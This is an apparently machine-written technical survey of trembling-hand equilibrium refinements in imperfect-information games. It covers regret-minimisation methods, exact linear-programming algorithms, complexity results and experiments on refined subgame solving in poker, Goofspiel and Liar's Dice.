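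In one quasi-perfect equilibrium, player 2 always guesses heads after a gift. A gift then lowers player 1's payoff by 2 with heads and by only 1 with tails, so under Myerson's rule almost all mistaken gifts come with tails, and heads is the wrong guess. In the only proper equilibrium, player 2 guesses each side half the time. By the same reasoning, player 2 replies Left a third of the time in the game with two doors, and this is also the limit of the agent form of quantal response.

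Properness has two versions. Normal-form proper equilibrium ranks complete plans and is always quasi-perfect. Extensive-form proper equilibrium ranks the actions at each information set, taking the player's own later mistakes into account, and is always an EFPE. In the stop-or-continue tree that Ganzfried uses, player 1 may continue under normal-form properness but must stop under extensive-form properness.

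### Regret minimisation beyond EFPE

In 2010, Miltersen and Sørensen showed that quasi-perfect play results from putting the minimum on whole sequences instead of single actions. A sequence of k own moves must have a weight of at least εᵏ, and every limit of the equilibria as ε shrinks is quasi-perfect. In the game with the 1.5 payment, "continue, take 0" must have a weight of ε² whether player 1 continues 1 per cent or 99 per cent of the time. Continuing more often therefore brings no extra slips. If c is the probability of continuing, player 1 earns

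1 + 0.5εc − (1 − ε)ε²

which increases with c. With a minimum of ε on every action, player 1 would earn 1 − (0.5ε − ε²)c, which decreases with c.

The exponent k is essential. Farina and Sandholm give an example in which using the same minimum ε for every sequence leads to irrational play. Player 1 can take a payoff of 2 at once or move on. Player 2 then chooses between a branch worth 0 and a branch where player 1 picks 1 or −2. Player 1 gives "move on" only the weight that the later minimums require, and so has to pick −2 half the time. Player 2 therefore chooses the second branch, however small ε is.

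Sequence minimums link a player's decisions, which usually rules out CFR's local minimisers, but these minimums still allow them because each leaves enough weight to meet the minimums below it. At an information set that follows k own moves and has total weight x, the program can give each of the n actions a weight of εᵏ⁺¹ and let regret matching divide the remaining x − nεᵏ⁺¹. The later minimums are fixed amounts, so any extra weight on an action passes down the tree without further trembles. The local minimisers therefore need values computed as in plain CFR, including the opponent's trembles but not the player's own.

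The gain from an alternative strategy is again a sum of local gains, each multiplied by the weight that the alternative can distribute freely at that information set. CFR's guarantee of order 1/√T therefore carries over to the averages in sequence form if ε is at most 1/n. In the one-sided version, only the opponent's strategy needs minimums, and the program updates its own strategy as in plain CFR. This argument has not been tested experimentally and covers only a fixed ε. The CFR variants in the earlier sections all apply trembles to single actions.

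CFR can also handle extensive-form proper equilibrium at a fixed ε. Ganzfried requires the action probabilities at each information set to be a mixture of the permutations of (1, ε, ε², …), scaled to sum to 1. This constraint applies to each information set separately, so the vertex method from 2017 works. Three actions give six vertices, but ten give 3.6 million, so larger decisions would need another local minimiser.

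Konicki and colleagues' algorithm, PBE-CFR, is also a regret-based method, but it doesn't use trembles. It runs regret matching on payoffs weighted by the player's current beliefs instead of the opponent's probability of reaching the information set, and it recomputes the beliefs after each iteration. The final strategy is a plain average of the action probabilities at each information set.

They state a convergence theorem for zero-sum games that bounds the regret at every information set by order 1/√T. The theorem relies on the regret of the averaged strategy being no larger than the average regret during the run. In CFR this follows from the linearity of payoffs in sequence form, but beliefs are not linear. Suppose player 1 in the game with two doors always enters by the north door in one iteration, and in the next enters by the south door 1 per cent of the time and otherwise stays out.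 Player 2's beliefs average to one half for each door, but the averaged strategy implies a belief of 99 per cent in the north door. Any proof has to account for this difference.

The experiments don't test the theorem, because the games were not zero-sum. On about 1,200 generated card games, ten times as many iterations reduced the largest regret only from 0.0104 to 0.0073. A rate of 1/√T would have cut it by two thirds. Running times were of the same order as for CFR. Konicki and colleagues also used the algorithm inside a program that builds simplified models of larger games. The algorithm gave better models than plain CFR on a card game, but neither was clearly better on a bargaining game.

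### Exact solutions by linear programming

A two-player zero-sum game in sequence form can be written as a linear program that maximises one player's guaranteed payoff. Trembles add constraints that set minimum probabilities. *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games* (2020) describes how Miltersen and Sørensen handled the limit as trembles go to zero by treating the tremble size ε as a symbol and computing with polynomials in ε. Farina and Gatti (2017), in *Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium Computation in Two-Player Games*, found the corresponding program for EFPE and proved that it can be solved in polynomial time for zero-sum games. Their algorithms also solve games in which players make mistakes at a fixed rate.

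Farina, Gatti and Sandholm (2018), in *Practical Exact Algorithm for Trembling-Hand Equilibrium Refinements in Games*, replaced most of the symbolic work with ordinary numerical solving. The solution of a linear program lies at a corner of the feasible set, and a basis is the list of variables that identifies this corner. As ε shrinks, the corner may move, but below some size of ε the same basis stays optimal. The algorithm has three steps:

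1. Choose a small ε and solve the program with the simplex method.
2. Test whether the basis stays optimal for all smaller ε.
3. If it does, compute the exact limit from this basis. Otherwise reduce ε and start again.

For a one-sided equilibrium of the entry game, let q be the probability that player 2 takes 5 and v the payoff that player 2 can guarantee against an opponent who doesn't tremble. Player 2 solves

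maximise ε(1 + 4q) + (1 − 2ε)v, subject to v ≤ 0, v ≤ 1 + 4q and 0 ≤ q ≤ 1

The solution is q = 1 and v = 0. Raising q gains 4ε per unit, and raising v gains 1 − 2ε. Both gains are positive for every ε between 0 and one half, so the basis is stable. At ε = 0, the gain from q is zero, so an ordinary solver can return any q.

In this program ε appears only in the objective, so a basis that is feasible for one ε is feasible for every other, and each new solve can start from the last basis. For two-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium, ε also appears in the constants of the constraints. For EFPE it appears in the constraint matrix, which the simplex method has to factorise repeatedly, so this computation is the least stable of the three.

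Three trembles of 10⁻⁶ have a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸, but ordinary floating-point numbers have only about 16 digits. Farina and Sandholm therefore start with a commercial solver at ε = 10⁻⁶, and if the basis is not stable, they solve again with 1,000-digit numbers. They divide ε by 1,000 after each further failure. The stability test uses exact fractions, so the answer is exact. The table gives the time to compute player 1's strategy on a single processor core.

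| Game | Sequences | Leaves | One-sided quasi-perfect | Quasi-perfect | EFPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, 5 ranks | 1,822 | 5,500 | 0.2 s | 0.9 s | 1.7 s |
| Leduc, 13 ranks | 12,014 | 98,956 | 8 s | 43 s | 96 s |
| Liar's Dice | 49,142 | 147,420 | 27 s | 138 s | 11 min |
| Poker endgame | 49,478 | 21.6 million | 20 min | failed | failed |

The endgame comes from the 2017 match in which the poker AI Libratus beat professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em, but it allows fewer bet sizes than Libratus used. The quasi-perfect program also succeeded for player 2, taking 12 minutes. According to Farina and Sandholm, refinement takes 10 to 100 times as long as computing an unrefined equilibrium with a commercial solver.

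For zero-sum games with up to about 150,000 leaves, an exact solver is therefore the better choice, and it needs no tremble schedule. These games include Leduc 5 and six-sided Liar's Dice, two of the seven games on which Ren and colleagues tested their adaptive method. Regret methods are necessary for much larger games, for EFPE in games like the endgame, and when the program can only sample the game.

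### Checking a regret method against an exact solution

For a fixed tremble, a best response that satisfies the minimum probabilities is enough to measure a regret method's error. A linear program also gives the exact value of the perturbed game, which helps find bugs.

The user can also use the exact solution to test whether the regret method's strategy is right in the limit. The two solutions' probabilities may differ because a game can have many equilibria. But in each perturbed zero-sum game, every equilibrium strategy is a best response to every equilibrium strategy of the opponent. The user can therefore take the opponent's exact strategy for a small ε and compute the value of each action against it, assuming the player's later moves are as good as the trembles allow. If the regret method gives substantial probability to an action that stays worse than another as ε shrinks, its strategy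 cannot be the limit of the perturbed games' equilibria. A strategy that passes this test may still not be such a limit.

With ε = 0.001, a solver tolerance of 10⁻⁶ can also hide the loss of a whole unit of payoff at a position reached only after two opponent mistakes.

### Complexity results from 2026

Polynomial-time algorithms for two-player zero-sum games have existed since 2008 for normal-form proper equilibrium, 2010 for quasi-perfect equilibrium and 2017 for EFPE. In November 2026, Ganzfried proved that extensive-form proper equilibrium can also be computed in time polynomial in the size of the full game tree, for such games with perfect recall and rational payoffs and chance probabilities. ChatGPT played a substantial role in developing the proof.

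The algorithm avoids listing all orderings of the actions by adding n² variables at an information set with n actions. It then solves the program at a single ε that is provably small enough for the basis to be stable. For a program with 1,000 equations, this ε is below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰. It can be written with polynomially many digits, which is enough for the theorem but not for a practical solver, and there is no efficient implementation yet.

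Zhang and colleagues showed in February 2026 that, outside zero-sum games, finding a normal-form proper equilibrium of a game tree is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. The problem is PPAD-complete for two players and FIXPₐ-complete for three or more, where FIXPₐ is the corresponding class for approximating Nash equilibria of many-player games. Their method also gives another polynomial-time algorithm for the zero-sum case, which compares the best payoffs available after each sequence instead of sorting exponentially many plans. Hou, Cao and Dang (2026), in *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, independently found a related characterisation for any number of players, and compute equilibria by following a smooth path.

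Zhang and colleagues also prove that the problem becomes NP-hard in polytope games, where each player picks a point from a set described by linear inequalities. Game trees in sequence form are a special case, so the positive result may not hold for trees with arbitrary linear budgets.

In a potential game, a single function tracks every player's gain from deviating. Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026) show in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* that, for these games, including those in tree form, finding a perfect equilibrium in which no player randomises is PLS-complete, meaning it is as hard as the hardest local search problems. They also show that checking whether a given strategy profile is a perfect equilibrium is NP-hard with three players, even if all players have the same payoffs.

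| Concept | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive-form proper | Two-player zero-sum trees with perfect recall | Polynomial time |
| Normal-form proper | Two-player trees with any payoffs | PPAD-complete |
| Normal-form proper | Trees with three or more players | FIXPₐ-complete |
| Normal-form proper | Polytope games | NP-hard |
| Perfect, without randomisation | Potential games, including trees | PLS-complete |

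### Does refinement improve play?

Farina and Sandholm played their one-sided strategies and the Nash strategies of two commercial solvers against imperfect opponents taken from successive stages of a CFR run. The one-sided strategies usually won more. In Liar's Dice, a commercial solver's strategy sometimes did better against fairly strong opponents, since an ordinary solver can find a good strategy by luck. They call the analysis a first smoke test, and it included no human opponents.

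A less computationally demanding alternative needs only two ordinary linear programs. According to lecture slides from MIT, the first computes the value of the game, and the second picks the equilibrium strategy that earns the most against a uniformly random opponent. This gives an undominated Nash equilibrium. It can still choose poor actions at some positions that play never reaches, but in earlier tests on small games it did as well as the trembling-hand refinements.

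The best evidence comes from subgame solving, in which a program refines a precomputed strategy, the blueprint, for the part of the game it has reached. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm studied this in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (January 2026). The program solves a gadget game, a version of the subgame with extra moves that let the opponent choose how to enter it. Every Nash equilibrium of the gadget game is safe, meaning that combining its subgame strategy with the blueprint is no more exploitable than using the blueprint alone. But positions that play never reaches in the gadget game may matter in the full game, so the choice of equilibrium can change exploitability.

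In one of their examples, player 2 secretly picks heads or tails, and player 1 either forfeits for −1 or guesses, winning 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The blueprint forfeits half the time and guesses heads half the time. In the resolving gadget, player 2 can decline to enter and take the payoff it would get against the blueprint. Any strategy for player 1 that does at least as well as the blueprint against both heads and tails is then an equilibrium strategy, including the blueprint, whose exploitability is 1. If player 2 sometimes enters by mistake, player 1 never forfeits, and the exploitability is at most 0.5.

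Kubíček and colleagues therefore add trembles only to the opponent's extra moves. They set the relative sizes of the trembles with a prior, either uniform or taken from the opponent's part of the blueprint. In the linear program, these trembles change only the objective, as in the one-sided program for the entry game. In CFR, they require the 2017 tremble update only at the extra information sets.

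They tested this on Leduc poker, five-card Goofspiel and a small Liar's Dice, using 25 blueprints taken from stages of a CFR run and 20 random ones. Each solve ran for 5,000 iterations with ε = 0.001. In some cases, the refined equilibria reduced the exploitability of the whole strategy by more than 50 per cent compared with unmodified CFR and linear programming. Adding a prior did not increase exploitability. Convergence took more iterations, but the results of stopping early were no worse than those without the prior.

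The resolving gadget gained more than the max-margin gadget, which maximises the smallest improvement over the blueprint. With the blueprint prior, the resolving gadget kept its safety guarantee and did about as well as unsafe solving, which assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint. Part of this gain comes from the information in the blueprint, not from refinement alone.

Kubíček and colleagues also played the methods against each other in seven-card Goofspiel and a larger Liar's Dice, using ten learned value functions to cut off the search. Unsafe solving did well in Goofspiel and badly in Liar's Dice, and the max-margin gadget did the reverse. The resolving gadget with the blueprint prior did well in both. They did not test full-size poker.

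Refinement cannot help if the gadget game has only one equilibrium. For example, if the blueprint for rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, then always playing rock is the only strategy that does at least as well as the blueprint against every reply. The program therefore stays fully exploitable no matter what trembles it adds.
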